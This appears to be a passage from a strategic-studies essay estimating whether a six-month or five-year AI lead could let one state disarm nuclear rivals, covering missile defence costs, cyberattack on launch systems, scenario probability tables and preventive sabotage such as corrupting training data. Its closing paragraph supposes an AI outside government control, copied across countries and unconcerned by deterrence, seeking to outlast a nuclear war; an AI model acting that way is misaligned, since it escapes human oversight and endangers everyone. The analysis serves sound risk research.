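The defender could respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which require advanced AI, but it would have to know it needed them. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would certainly notice millions of new sensors in the ocean but might not notice a breakthrough in analysing existing data. An unnoticed breakthrough of this kind is probably the most plausible way for a short lead to become dangerous.

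#### Missile defence

Winter-Levy writes that a missile defence that might stop North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's, could cost the United States $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Pimpale thinks AI could make such projects affordable by cutting the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more. If interceptors cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

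That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, because a tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic given Pimpale's own figures for two rocket companies. They spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on making and launching their products, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold, and the cost of making and launching would also have to fall three- to fivefold to reach a factor of ten. Pimpale replies that many bought components are expensive mainly because of engineering work. For example, a device that a satellite uses to find its orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

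Even a perfect missile defense would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a port.

#### Cyberattack

Hacking is the hardest route to assess. Goldstein and Salib (2025) reply to Aschenbrenner in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons are old technology and are not connected to networks an enemy could hack. The systems that carry launch orders might be more vulnerable, but states build several of them. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch automatically if its leaders were dead. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real networks without appearing to start a war.

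A threatened state could make itself harder to disarm by authorizing more officers to launch nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. Goldstein and Salib add that a state could even threaten to set off its own hidden stockpile and ruin the climate for everyone. These measures could preserve deterrence, but they would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

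The sceptics have the stronger case as long as the defender knows about the threat and has time to respond. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. But that conclusion depends on nuclear weapons remaining easier to hide than to find, and AI might change that.

### Assumptions for the three cases

In each case, the leader and its strongest rival start with equal armies and economies. Both armies are competent and take three years to field a new weapon. The leader has to overcome four rivals, one at a time, and a method that disarms the strongest also works on the others. A disarmed rival gives in and stays beaten. These last assumptions favour the leader.

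The estimated chances of winning battles and wars are based on the historical record. Nobody has ever tried to disarm a nuclear rival, so the chances given for that are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

### Six months ahead at ordinary research speed

If AI does not speed up weapons research, a six-month lead in AI gives no lead in weapon design. The leader gains only better software for planning, targeting and intelligence. Suppose this makes its forces up to 20 per cent more effective.

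A six-month lead fails at the first link in the chain from an AI lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Attackers with between 1.0 and 1.5 times the defender's numbers won 55 per cent of their battles, so an edge this small would be hard to detect in a list of results. The leader would have a 50 to 55 per cent chance of winning a war, according to the formula relating resources to the odds of winning. It would have almost no chance of disarming its rival, because its AI is only six months ahead and the rival's submarines would still be at sea.

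### Six months ahead with research ten times faster

Now the leader's designs get as much as 4.5 years ahead. If half the work is building and testing, they get only about five months ahead. Either way, the leader can replace about a tenth of its army's equipment before the rival has equally good AI. If the new equipment were twice as effective as the old, the army as a whole would be only 10 per cent better. New software could improve all the equipment, so suppose the total gain is as much as 50 per cent. That would give the leader a 55 to 59 per cent chance of winning a battle and a 50 to 60 per cent chance of winning a war.

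The danger is that software alone might find the rival's launchers and submarines in data the leader already has, or might disable the rival's command network. Within about six months, the leader would have to discover the method, trust it without a full test and act on it. An estimate of 1 to 10 per cent for the chance of success seems reasonable. The lower figure is closer to what Winter-Levy and Lalwani's arguments imply, and the higher one allows for a breakthrough that the rival never notices.

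### Five years ahead and ten times richer

If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3 per cent a year, the other has to grow by about 63 per cent a year to be ten times as large as its rival after five years. That is faster than most readings of Aschenbrenner's "10s of percent", so this case assumes an industrial explosion as well as a long lead.

At tenfold research speed, the leader's designs would be 45 years ahead by the end of the period. Because designs take three years to reach the army, its weapons would be up to 18 years ahead of its rival's, close to the gap in 1991. If building and testing took up half the work, the gap in weapons would be less than two years, but the leader would still have ten times the resources. States with both better arms and more resources won an estimated 96 per cent of the wars they started. For states with only a ten-to-one advantage in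 resources, the estimate is about 83 per cent.

Wealth also makes missile defence more affordable. A leader with ten times its rival's output could keep up even if each interceptor cost $10 million and each missile cost $1 million. It could also place sensors across the sea and build huge numbers of decoys and drones. But the rival would have five years to watch this happen and hide its weapons better. The estimated chance of disarming it is 10 to 60 per cent, a wide range because so little is known.

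| | Six months ahead, ordinary research | Six months ahead, research ten times faster | Five years ahead, ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fielded advantage | Up to 1.2 times as effective | Up to 1.5 times as effective | Ten times the resources, weapons 2–18 years newer |
| 2. Wins a battle | About 55% | 55–59% | 87–100% |
| 3. Wins a war if nobody uses nuclear weapons | 50–55% | 50–60% | 83–96% |
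| 4. Disarms its strongest rival | Under 1% | 1–10% | 10–60% |
| 5. Beats the other three rivals | 13–16% | 13–22% | 57–88% |
| Chance of domination if links 3 to 5 are independent | Under 0.1% | 0.1–1% | 5–50% |
| Chance if disarming the first rival settles everything | Under 1% | 1–10% | 10–60% |
| Link that limits the result most | 1 | 1 and 4 | 4 |

(Battles are part of a war, so the totals leave out the second row.)

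The two totals differ because the links are probably not independent. A cyberweapon that could stop a nuclear launch could probably also cripple the rival's other forces and those of every other state. A state that had disarmed its rivals would also be the only one with usable nuclear weapons, and it would have hundreds of them, unlike the United States in the 1940s. The second total is therefore closer to the truth if the leader wins by hacking, and the first is closer if it wins by outbuilding its rivals.

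Both totals are too high if disarmed rivals keep resisting. Great powers that fought weaker states to impose a policy succeeded less than a third of the time. At that rate, the highest figure for the richest leader would fall from 60 to about 20 per cent, unless machines could police the conquered countries.

A leader that can't disarm its rivals could still gain a great deal. Goldstein and Salib expect it to win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers fight over interests that neither would risk its cities for. If China had such a lead, the United States could still defend its own territory but might have to give up the South China Sea. Wealth alone would probably not gain the leader much more. The United States and South Korea have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, as Winter-Levy notes, but can't make it do things it strongly opposes.

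### Rivals who attack before the lead matures

All these estimates assume that the rivals wait, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten any project that might give one of them a monopoly on power, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A rival could start by spying and then secretly corrupt the project's training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power, and finally use missiles. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

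Some evidence suggests that states think this way. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Katzke and Futerman describe a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. China could reasonably make the same plans against the United States.

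But the United States did not attack China's programme, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States have often considered preventive attacks on other great powers' weapons programmes and decided against them. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power, so nuclear deterrence protects the leader and the rival from each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion because, in its model, whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Waiting would make more sense if second place were tolerable.

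Sabotage is more likely than bombing, and it would probably delay a project rather than end it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state train the same AI without a huge data centre. They also note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wartime.

The threat of attack by rivals matters most for the largest lead, a five-year boom, because rivals would have both a reason to attack and time to do it. A six-month lead at ordinary speed gives them little reason to attack, and a six-month lead with faster research gives them little time. If rivals had an even chance of stopping the leader during the boom, the leader's chance of domination would fall by half.

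The leader might also attack too early. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists aggressors who expected new technology to bring a quick victory, including Germany with its railways in 1914 and the United States with its helicopters in Vietnam. A leader that trusted its AI's estimate of where every missile was could make the same mistake, with far worse consequences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for either danger by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If several states did this, each would have less to fear from another state getting ahead.

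### What the record cannot rule out

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful atomic power as "moonshine". Twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A complete list of earlier wars would not have helped anyone predict this, and a list that ends in 2026 can't rule out that a superhuman AI might invent an equally surprising weapon. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent a new way to find submarines.

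The atomic bomb did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union, so even a surprising new weapon may not give a decisive advantage. To give one, it would have to work against hidden forces, on a large scale, the first time anyone used it. The more of these conditions a proposed weapon meets, the less the historical win rates apply to it.

The historical record offers even less evidence about a lead held by an AI that no government controls. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening things that leaders value, such as their cities, their people and their own lives. An AI might value none of them. It could have copies running in several countries, including the one that wanted to retaliate, and it would not need loyal officers or a public willing to fight. But it would still need electricity and chips, so a nuclear war would threaten its survival until robots could maintain the power stations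 and factories without human help.
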